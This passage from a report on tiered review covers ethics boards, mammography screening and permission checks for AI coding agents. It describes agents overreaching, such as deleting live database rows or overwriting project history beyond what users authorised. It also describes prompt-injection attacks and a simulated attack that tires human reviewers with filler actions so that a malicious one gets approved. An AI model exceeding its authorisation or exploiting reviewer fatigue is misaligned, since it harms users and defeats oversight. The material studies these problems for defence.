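Lighter tiers usually shorten the wait. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, the median first review took 25 days if it was expedited and 48 if it went to the full board. In figures published in 2016 for ten large boards of the Department of Veterans Affairs, reviews of 277 sampled studies took an average of 112 days, nearly twice the 60-day goal set by an expert panel. At those boards, expedited reviews were about 44 days shorter than full-board ones, though Green's team had found that expedited review saved no time. The board mattered more than the tier, since the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest after allowing for the level of review.

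Exempt studies should have been the quickest to review, but they took about as long as full-board ones, largely because they also had to go through a separate research committee. Excluding that committee's time, exempt reviews were about 21 days shorter than full-board ones, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 41 days. A designer who creates a light tier should therefore check what else its cases have to wait for. For example, letting an agent's payment skip the manager saves little time if the payment still waits for the finance department's weekly sign-off.

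Adding an earlier check doesn't necessarily reduce the work of later reviewers. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* reports that the median time ethics boards took rose from 24 to 30 days after institutions introduced or changed committees that examine a study's science. Studies that had been through such a committee passed the ethics board faster than other studies both before and after the change, but they also took longer than before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the rise.

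Waiting times are also a poor measure of attention, because a study can wait 100 days and then get a three-minute review. The available evidence suggests that the lighter tiers let boards handle more studies, but there is no good evidence that boards gave serious studies more thought. At busy boards, the growing number of submissions probably took up the time saved. A company that adopts tiers could prevent this by deciding beforehand how much time each serious case must get.

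### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Research on AI agents has directly counted what reviewers miss, which the ethics-board research has not. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command could not run it, because only the displayed text had changed.

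The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, lower than their rate on the rest. If both had checked every command, they would have caught 943, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

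Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue well, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the decline could come from differences between testers rather than from individual testers getting worse.

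Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Even if every tester had kept catching dangerous commands at the early rate of 17 percent, they would have missed 83 percent of them. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. A company that cuts its prompts from 100 a day to 20 should expect some improvement, but it can't assume that reviewers will check the remaining 20 carefully.

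The biggest doubt about the study is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They had no code or customers to lose, and people who assume a test environment is disposable have little reason to refuse anything. Developers protecting their own database would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and developers with a deadline may be more rushed than paid testers. The 13.6 percent figure is better read as a warning about prompts of this kind than as the catch rate of professional reviewers in general.

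The comparison also measures only how often dangerous commands were missed, not how often safe ones were refused. A reviewer who refused every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but would have been useless in practice. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and it had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap is 75 percentage points, so these problems are unlikely to reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

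Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, where people had their own work at stake. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, nobody had assigned users to a mode, and people who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves will do their riskiest work under manual approval. The real sessions are therefore consistent with the experiment but add only modest support.

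### Why people reject plans more often than prompts

Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A low rejection rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. If five prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will reject only 0.5 percent of the prompts. A reviewer who rejects 3 percent at random looks stricter but on average lets through 97 percent of the dangerous ones. The rejection rate is informative only when someone knows which prompts the reviewer should have rejected, as the vendor did in the experiment with the swapped command.

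Plans and prompts also require different kinds of judgement. A user who rejects a plan may want the feature built another way, so many of the 39 percent are probably requests for changes unrelated to danger. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, but many can't tell what a long shell command will do. They see a plan before the work begins, so sending it back wastes little work, while refusing a command can leave a job half finished. People who ask to see a plan first may also be more careful than average.

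A fairer comparison would be to hide a harmful step in a plan and count how many users notice it. Until someone runs that experiment, the figures don't show that people are better at catching danger in plans.

Asking reviewers to approve plans reduces the number of questions, because one decision can cover dozens of steps. But that approval doesn't cover steps that the agent improvises later. Someone who had approved a sensible plan for the agent at Railway, for example, would probably not have seen the database deletion in it. Plan approval therefore works best if the agent must stop and ask again before doing anything serious that the plan didn't include.

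### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

Reducing the number of questions can make a system safer even if some of the omitted questions were worth asking. Turan showed how this could happen in a simulation that used the same 125 hard agent actions as the test of agreement. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a cut-off run at once, and the rest go to a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

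*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C* reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60 percent at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onward.

The guard's cut-off for escalating actions is safest at an intermediate setting. A high cut-off lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends nearly all of them to a reviewer who is often too tired to stop them.

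| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions, or 66 percent, needed approval or a block, so the safest share to review was close to the share that deserved a review. That share would presumably be much lower in an ordinary workload, where most actions are harmless, so neither 64 nor 72 percent should be a target.

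The simulation's main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data from people. Turan acknowledges this and says the result follows directly from the assumption. Results from Anthropic's testers support the curve's direction but not its height. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never falls below 20 percent, whereas the testers caught only 17 percent when they were fresh. Real reviewers may lose much less to fatigue than the simulated one because they catch less to begin with.

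The result also depends on the order of the reviews. Turan's reviewer takes actions as they come, so harmless ones can use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk ones would come at the end of the queue and couldn't make the earlier reviews worse. A lender with a daily pile of applications or an ethics board with an agenda can sort cases this way. A person supervising a live agent usually can't, because each prompt holds up the work until someone answers it.

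Turan also simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with harmless filler. The reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews. When the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 pieces of filler got the malicious action approved 40 percent of the time. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 pieces of filler, but by 250 the reviewer was just as tired as under the stricter guard. Escalating less therefore delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. An hourly limit on an agent's approval requests, after which it has to stop, would block the attacks that remain, but it would also let an attacker easily halt the agent's work.

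### A worked example

This invented example shows how tiers, errors in assignment and limited attention interact. A company's AI systems make 10,000 decisions a day, of which 500 are serious and 9,500 are routine. Two percent of the serious decisions are wrong, and each error causes 100 units of loss. Only 0.1 percent of the routine decisions are wrong, and each error causes one unit of loss.

Without any review, the company expects 10 serious errors a day, which cost 1,000 units, and 9.5 routine errors, which cost 9.5. The total is 1,009.5. Its reviewers can examine up to 500 decisions a day and catch 80 percent of the errors in them. If they get more than 500, they spread the same attention more thinly, and the catch rate falls in proportion:

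catch rate = 80% × 500 / number of reviews

If the company sends them all 10,000 decisions, they catch only 4 percent of errors, and the loss barely moves.

| What the reviewers get | Reviews a day | Catch rate | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 1,009.5 |
| Every decision | 10,000 | 4% | 969 |
| All serious decisions and nothing else | 500 | 80% | 209.5 |
| Four-fifths of the serious decisions | 400 | 80% | 369.5 |
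| All serious decisions and a tenth of the routine ones | 1,450 | 28% | 733 |
| Four-fifths of the serious decisions and a tenth of the routine ones | 1,350 | 30% | 772 |

With perfect tiers, the reviewers prevent 80 percent of the serious loss, and the company accepts the small loss from routine decisions. If the assigner misses a fifth of the serious decisions, the loss rises by 160 units. Wrongly sending a tenth of the routine decisions to review raises the loss far more, because it adds 950 reviews to a team that can handle 500.

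Routine decisions outnumber serious ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate can overload the reviewers. In this example, unnecessary reviews of only 1.3 percent of routine decisions, or 125 a day, would raise the loss to about 369 units, as much as missing a fifth of the serious decisions does. A designer who tests an assigner mainly on serious cases could easily overlook a rate that low. The stricter-of-two rule for independent assigners would produce more false alarms.

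The example also shows that the earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile applies only if reviewers have time to spare. Once they are at capacity, each extra review makes all the others slightly worse. Adding one routine decision to the 500 serious ones prevents an average loss of 0.0008 units but lets through about 1.6 more units of serious loss, 2,000 times as much. If attention is spread in this way, adding a case to a full queue reduces the total loss only when its expected loss is above the average of the cases already there.

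#### If reviewers didn't tire

These results depend on the assumption that the catch rate falls above 500 reviews. If reviewers instead caught 80 percent of errors however many decisions they examined, reviewing everything would bring the loss down to 201.9, slightly better than perfect tiers. False alarms would waste money but do no other harm, and the last row of the table would improve from 772 to about 369. Missing serious decisions would be the only assignment error that mattered much for safety.

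Even if reviewers didn't tire, reviewing everything would be a poor bargain, because the company would pay for 9,500 extra reviews a day to prevent 7.6 units of loss. But the reason for the tiers would then be cost, and a company willing to pay could reasonably escalate almost anything doubtful. If reviewers do tire, the company can't prevent more loss that way without hiring more of them. Doubling the reviewers' capacity to 1,000 a day would be worthwhile, reducing the 772 to about 535, but removing the false alarms would reduce it to 369.5 with the existing staff.

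It is therefore worth finding out how steeply real reviewers' performance declines, since the existing evidence doesn't settle it. Anthropic's result covers only one kind of prompt and people with nothing at stake. Fifty prompts isn't a safe limit, because performance was already poor before the change at that point. The assumed starting rate of 80 percent is also generous. At the testers' early rate of 17 percent, perfect tiers would reduce the loss only to 839.5, and the company would gain more from better reviews than from better tiers.

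### Fitting the queue to the reviewers

It is safer to base the tiers on how many cases reviewers can read properly than to set the tiers first and then discover how many reviews they generate, as most schemes do. If three people can each read 40 cases a day properly, the cut-off for the heavier tier should be set so that it takes the 120 cases with the largest expected losses. If cases below the cut-off still seem too dangerous to let through, the company needs more reviewers or must reduce the possible losses with backups, spending caps and delays, because lowering the cut-off alone only makes the reviews hurried.

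A designer can also look for reviews that never change a decision. If people have approved 600 requests to install a well-known software package and refused none, the refusal rate is probably below 0.5 percent, and a rule could allow that package automatically. But tired reviewers who click through requests also approve everything, so before removing a review, someone should carefully check a sample of the approved cases to confirm they were harmless.

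Grouping similar cases reduces the number of reviews. An agent that needs to rename 40 files can ask once and show the whole list, and an ethics board can read one summary of the harms in a trial instead of 53 separate reports. But approving a group is at least as risky as approving its most dangerous item. A request to "clean up 40 files" could include one that nobody has backed up, so a program should first pick out any item that would need its own review.

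On some days there will still be more cases than the reviewers can handle, and the company should decide in advance what happens then. For irreversible actions, the best default is to wait. A late payment or a delayed deletion usually does less harm than a wrong one, and the agent can often do other work in the meantime. Waiting also does harm, as the 112 days at the Veterans Affairs boards suggest, and it is the wrong default for urgent actions. For those, the company could let the agent take a limited, reversible step, such as disconnecting one machine during an attack, and have a person review it afterwards.

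The order of work also affects how much attention each case gets. Boards that left annual reviews to the last 15 minutes gave them the least attention, perhaps without meaning to. A company can schedule serious cases at the start of a shift and assign routine approvals to other reviewers. Otherwise, the day's one dangerous request may reach a reviewer who has just approved 50 harmless ones.

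## Choosing who or what reviews at each tier

Software could answer those 50 harmless requests and leave the dangerous one to someone who isn't worn out. Designers of a scheme can choose from five main kinds of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Cost per case | Speed | Typical errors | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing once written | Instant | Misses what its author didn't foresee | Plainly harmless actions, and hard limits such as spending caps |
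| Automated classifier | Cents | Seconds | Misses hidden effects, misjudges what the user authorised | The large middle tier of agent actions |
| One person | Minutes to hours of work | Minutes to days | Inattention, personal tolerance for risk | Serious cases that depend on context |
| Two independent people | Slightly over twice one person | Longer than one, if they disagree | Mistakes that both make | Serious errors that are easy to overlook |
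| Panel | Hours of several people's time | Days to weeks | Haste, inconsistency between panels | New or disputed uses of a system |

### What each kind of reviewer misses

Fixed rules are consistent, but they cover only what their author thought of. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave a coding agent 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, the user asked the agent to run a project's deployment tool, which also overwrote source code. Without an approval step, 72 percent of the tasks ended in harm, and 70 percent still did with a checker that relied mainly on fixed rules, because nothing in the commands looked wrong. A rule that limits effects, such as a daily cap on payments, avoids this weakness.

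A classifier can judge commands that no rule covers, but if it is given only text, it can miss the same harms that rules miss. When Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, 63 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, saves a snapshot, runs the command in a sealed-off workspace and gives a language model a short report of what changed. The model then keeps or undoes the changes. With Caper, 8 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1 percent of matching tasks whose tools were harmless. Without the report, the same model allowed harm in 18 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 62 percent of the harmless ones.

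Each approval took about three seconds, and the language model cost about two cents per task. These are the designers' own results from one run of each task, with no attacker trying to fool the check. Caper also can't undo an email or a payment once it has left the workspace, so the designers cut off network access. Better information helped Anthropic's classifier too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on such attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

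A single human reviewer costs far more per case but can find out things that aren't in the file, for example by phoning the colleague whose job an agent proposes to cancel. The wait depends mostly on the queue. According to Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*, in the third quarter of 2026 the university's ethics board finished three-quarters of its expedited reviews, which a single member can do, within 11 days. It finished three-quarters of its full-board reviews within 41 days.

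When two people assess each case independently, somebody has to settle their disagreements, so if they disagree on a share *d* of cases, each case takes 2 + *d* assessments on average. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* applies this arithmetic to ratings of medical trials. In earlier research, pairs of people agreed on 16 to 81 percent of ratings, which means 2.84 to 2.19 assessments per trial. Replacing one person with a language model that agreed with the other about half the time would reduce the human work to 1.49 assessments per trial. However, nobody would recheck a wrong answer that the person and the model agreed on.

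Two people can also overlook the same thing. Germany's breast-screening programme has two radiologists read each scan, but it detected only about 70 percent of cancers in the figures cited by *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the remaining cancers probably weren't visible at the time.

A panel can include a lawyer, an engineer and someone who speaks for the people affected. That mix is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but a panel is far too slow to review single actions. Larger groups also aren't necessarily more consistent. When pairs of animal-research committees reviewed the same proposals, their decisions were statistically unrelated.

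### Two-stage automated review

A classifier that stops every doubtful action annoys users, and one that reasons carefully about every action is slow and expensive. Anthropic's auto mode combines the two approaches. For each action that the routing rules don't let through, a language model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. Allowed actions run immediately. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

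Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show the effect of the second look.

| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped, among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real overreaching ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look trades one error for the other because it can only release actions. It never sees a dangerous action that the first filter allowed, so it can't reduce the misses. Each time it wrongly releases an action, it adds one. In symbols,

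false-alarm rate = *f* × *s*

miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

where *f* and *m* are the first filter's false-alarm and miss rates, *s* is the share of its false alarms that the second look upholds, and *r* is the share of its correct stops that the second look releases. Anthropic's figures imply that *s* is about 5 percent and *r* about 11 percent. The second look therefore corrects 95 percent of the false alarms, at the price of releasing one in nine of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

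Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. Suppose that five in 10,000 actions are dangerous. For every 10,000 actions, the second look then spares about 810 harmless ones from being blocked and lets through an average of about 0.5 more dangerous ones. It is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 1,600 times as much harm as a false alarm. In Claude Code, a false alarm does little harm because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. If each false alarm costs 50 cents, the second look is worthwhile as long as the average miss costs less than about $780.

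For actions as damaging as deleting a live database, a company could skip the second check and send whatever the first filter stops to a person. It couldn't do this for every action, since an 8.5 percent false-alarm rate on 100,000 actions a day would produce about 8,500 needless reviews daily.

#### What 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17 percent means nine of the 52 actions were missed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The first filter's 6.6 percent corresponds to 3.4 actions, which may be an average over several runs. The second look therefore added five or six misses. Because it can only add misses, the direction of the change isn't in doubt, but its size is very uncertain.

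The sample is also biased, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and a classifier may well miss more of those too. Anthropic also tuned the first filter on this set, so 6.6 percent is probably optimistic. The 52 cases are enough to rule out a miss rate of 1 or 2 percent on actions like these, but not to compare two good versions of the classifier. To reliably tell a 17 percent miss rate from a 10 percent one, Anthropic would need about 370 cases for each version if it tested them on separate samples.

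The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed dangerous actions at a far higher rate than Anthropic found, though they caution that the two rates aren't comparable.

### A randomised trial of tiering

The strongest evidence on using software to set the depth of review comes from breast-cancer screening. Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine every scan, although most scans show no sign of cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which scans need a second radiologist.

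Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

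*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the scans in the AI group went to a single reader. That implies about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45 percent less work. The measured reduction was 44.2 percent.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's figures for cancers found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the later results, on cancers missed, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

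| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. But most of the additional ones were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* treats this as a sign of real benefit.

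AusDoc's headline overstates the result on interval cancers. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and they only narrowly did. Still, the AI group did about as well or better on every measure in the table, with slightly more than half the reading work.

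The trial can't show how much of this came from the tiers. The AI group differed from the other group in how many radiologists read each scan and in the help those radiologists got, and that help may have made up for the missing second reader. A company that copied the sorting but gave its single reviewer no help might do worse.

MASAI also doesn't show that low-scoring cases can go without human review, because every scan had at least one human reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used old scans to estimate what would happen if nobody read those with scores of 1 to 5. Radiologists would have been spared 54 percent of the scans in the sample, but 15 of the 949 cancers they had found would have been missed.

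#### Why breast screening could test its tiers

Several conditions made this trial possible, and AI agents meet only some of them. The researchers could compare the new scheme with an established standard, double reading. They could also learn about many misses, because a cancer that screening overlooks often causes symptoms and is diagnosed within two years. A wrongly refused loan leaves no comparable trace. A scan also can't change its appearance to get a lower score, as an applicant or an agent can.

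MASAI also had enough cancers to compare the two groups, nearly 800 in total. A company could run the same kind of trial on invoices if a few in every 1,000 are wrong and an accountant eventually finds the errors. But if only one action in 100,000 is disastrous, a trial as large as MASAI would include about one disaster and show almost nothing about how to prevent them.

Randomly assigning women to the lighter tier was also easier to justify because a radiologist still examined every scan. A company that wants to test a lighter tier on serious actions could keep a similar safeguard, such as a 48-hour delay on deletions.

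### Smaller panels and language models in ethics review

UK research ethics review has an option between a single reviewer and a full committee. Under proportionate review, a sub-committee handles studies that raise "no material ethical issues". Its members can work by email, by teleconference or in a meeting, and can refer a study to the full committee, according to *Help*, the guidance for IRAS, the UK's online application system. Decisions under proportionate review are due within 21 days instead of 60, according to the British Academy of Audiology.

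A fixed rule can keep some studies out of this tier. The University of Aberdeen's *No Material Ethical Issues Tool*, an older checklist, always sends drug trials and prison research to a full meeting. Reviewers judge most other studies with the help of a table.

IRAS describes proportionate review as just as rigorous as full review, but a comparison of the two on the same applications would be better evidence than the service's own description. Many applications submitted for proportionate review don't qualify, according to the Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review toolkit*, and transferring them to a full committee causes delay. The authority addresses this with a questionnaire that takes no more than five minutes. It also plans to add fast-track, light-touch and, where appropriate, self-assessment tracks, according to its *Ethics review advisory group minutes*.

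*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving ethics boards their own language models. A board would train a model on its past decisions and let it look up local policies. The model would check applications for missing documents and contradictions, make a preliminary analysis, and compare each case with earlier ones. People would still make the difficult judgements and the final decisions.

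Consistency checking is probably the most promising of these uses because, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out, boards lack a searchable record of their past decisions. But a model trained on those decisions can repeat past mistakes, just as people can when they follow a bad precedent.

Tests so far cover much simpler tasks than the proposal would require. In an early study that Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe, four language models each found several ethical issues in seven case studies but left out important ones. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models could accurately extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research documents (*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*). A model that can find the paragraph on risks can't necessarily judge whether the risk is minimal. ADA News'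 *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes another study, in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review and the investigators still wanted people to check the output.

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a related system that sorts patients rather than studies. The software classes each patient as eligible for a cancer trial, ineligible or ambiguous, and emails the investigator about the ambiguous ones. It made no errors on the test cases, whereas human reviewers sometimes admitted patients who didn't qualify or settled an ambiguous case too soon. But language models had written the cases, each with a known answer, and real records are messier. The third category is useful because a reviewer that has to say yes or no will sometimes guess.

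None of these tests measured whether a board makes better decisions with a model's help. Researchers could test this by giving the same applications to boards with and without the model and counting the serious problems each group finds.

### Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent

An AI reviewer gives little protection against mistakes that it would have made itself. Suppose a classifier misses 80 percent of the dangerous actions that stem from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, and 10 percent of the other dangerous actions. If shared misunderstandings cause 30 percent of the agent's dangerous actions, the overall miss rate is 31 percent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10). A test that used only planted attacks would measure a miss rate of 10 percent, because those attacks don't come from the agent's misunderstandings.

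Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Its classifier missed 5.7 percent of invented data leaks but 17 percent of real overreaching actions. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what the user had authorised. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The agent had apparently read the request the same way. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The invented leaks may have been more blatant, though, so the gap doesn't prove shared errors.

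Asking the same model several times helps only a little. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using AI agents on five health care safety tests. A majority vote among copies of one model beat a single answer on only two of the five, and one of those gains was within the margin of error. Their system, which gave agents different roles, such as nurse and specialist, and let them pass a case upward, beat the single answer on all five tests with the same underlying model. Different roles may therefore help more than extra votes.

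Letting an agent check its own work also worked poorly. One of the systems that Wu and colleagues tested showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. With this system, 35 percent of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm, compared with 7 percent when Caper did the checking inside the same coding tool. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. But Caper also used a different model and judged each command before its effects became permanent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking.

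Some AI reviewers catch attacks that fool the agent. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that agents read. The attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against an OpenAI model with full access, and 6 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Other differences between the two modes may explain part of the drop.

A reviewer model from a different developer is less likely to share the agent's mistakes, but it will probably still share some, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A company can measure the overlap by collecting actions its own agent got wrong and counting how many the reviewer would have allowed.

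### When to use a person

The main advantage of automated reviewers is consistent scrutiny, which Anthropic's classifier maintained better in long sessions than the 1,053 testers did. Software is the only realistic choice for reviewing thousands of moderately risky actions a day.

A person can be held accountable in a way that software can't. A named approver can explain a refused loan to the applicant, and can lose a job for approving carelessly. Porsdam Mann and colleagues take seriously the objection that a board would abdicate its moral responsibility by delegating ethical judgements to AI, even partially. But accountability improves decisions only if the approver has the time and authority to refuse. An employee who has to clear 400 requests a day has little time to review each one, and will mostly take the blame for whatever the software proposed.

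People can also supply missing context. In a side study by Kim and colleagues, feedback from clinicians raised the AI system's accuracy in medical triage from 40 to 60 percent. Some context can go into software instead, as Caper's reports show, but a program can't account for a dispute between the company and a supplier unless somebody has recorded it.

Human reviewers' errors are independent of the agent's only if the reviewers examine the evidence themselves, not just the agent's summary. Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that board members may engage less deeply with an application if they think a model has already done the hard part.

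For agents, fixed rules should handle harmless actions and enforce hard limits, a classifier should review most other actions, and a person should review the few that are both severe and irreversible. A second person is worth adding when a mistake would be both disastrous and easy to overlook. A panel should decide whether to deploy the agent at all.

If the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, a person who reviews only the actions it stops will never see those 17 percent. A fixed rule should therefore send every severe and irreversible action to a person, even if the classifier would have allowed it. Low confidence is also a poor trigger on its own. The agents in Kim and colleagues' system often requested a clinician when they reported high confidence, mainly because they rated the risk to the patient as high or critical. A rule that escalated only doubtful cases would not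 have sent those cases to the clinician.

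## Checking the tiers against outcomes and changing them

To find out whether sending every severe and irreversible action to a person prevents disasters, a company has to look at what happens afterwards. Ethics boards have rarely done this, and some critics cite the missing evidence as a reason to abolish them.

### What ethics boards didn't measure

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 studies of ethics review published from 1979 to 2014. About three-quarters examined administrative processes. Sixty-one examined how much ethics boards vary and 54 how long reviews take, but only seven involved research participants, the people boards exist to protect. None of the 198 was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term precisely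 enough to measure it. One team that wanted to follow approved studies over the long term had trouble getting its own ethical approval, because the researchers running those studies hadn't consented to let the team read their applications.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found the same gap in federal oversight. An HHS office and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules. Neither agency had assessed whether boards protect participants, although federal bodies had been recommending ways to find out since the late 1990s. In its letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The Accountability Office recommended that HHS bring experts together to look for measures of effectiveness. HHS held the meetings but adopted no new measures, and the Accountability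 Office now lists the recommendation as implemented.

### The dispute over abolishing prior review

The legal scholar Carl Schneider concluded in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that ethics boards do more harm than good and that the government should abandon them. The historian Zachary Schrag argued more narrowly in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences* that boards lack the expertise to judge social science research and put pointless restrictions on it. According to *Research approvals iceberg*, his book *Ethical Imperialism* traces how rules designed mainly for medicine came to cover social scientists who had little say in writing them.

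The critics argue that review has known burdens but unproven benefits. Green's team spent 4,680 hours getting a single observational study approved, and delaying a trial can also delay a treatment. Some evidence also suggests that boards neglect their main task. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 board panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases, but half of the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits. For studies above minimal risk, 21 percent of the reviews didn't cover ways to reduce the risk. Some members may have considered these points beforehand and seen nothing to discuss, so the figures don't prove neglect.

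Defenders reply that prevented harm is hard to see. If a researcher drops a dangerous idea because no board would pass it, nobody records the harm avoided. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, points out that there is no comparable group of participants in unreviewed research. He adds that a comparison between individual boards would miss the lasting effect of the whole system. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises HHS on protecting research participants, notes that boards judge whether a study's risks are acceptable and can't remove them all, so harm in an approved study doesn't prove that the review failed.

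The defenders are right that boards could be useful even if nobody has measured the benefit. But they could say the same of a system that prevented nothing, so this argument can't justify the burden of running the boards.

Cutting back review is easier to defend than abolishing it. If boards disappeared and had been preventing serious abuse, participants in risky trials would suffer. Low-risk research involves much less harm to prevent, so long delays are harder to justify. Researchers could also test lighter review without leaving anyone unprotected. Boards can already give qualifying studies either expedited or full review, so a university could randomly assign half to each and compare the delays, the changes reviewers requested and the problems that emerged later.

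### The veterans' audits

In *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, Tsan and Puglisi (2023) tried to count outcomes, using audits from 107 Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities between 2010 and 2021. Auditors checked consent forms every year and examined about a third of active studies in more depth. The most direct measure of physical or psychological harm was the number of local incidents that boards had judged serious, unexpected and at least probably related to the research.

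The rate fell from 1.19 incidents per 100 audited studies in 2010 to 0.37 in 2021, a drop of about 70 percent. But it varied widely in between, reaching 1.13 in 2015 and 1.09 in 2018. Comparing 2011, when it was 1.21, with 2018 would show a drop of only 10 percent. Pooling the years reduces the effect of these swings. The pooled rate was about 0.79 in the first six years and 0.53 in the last six, a fall of a third. The share of consent forms that were missing or unsigned fell from 0.36 percent in 2012 to 0.03 percent in 2016, then rose to 0.39 percent in 2021.

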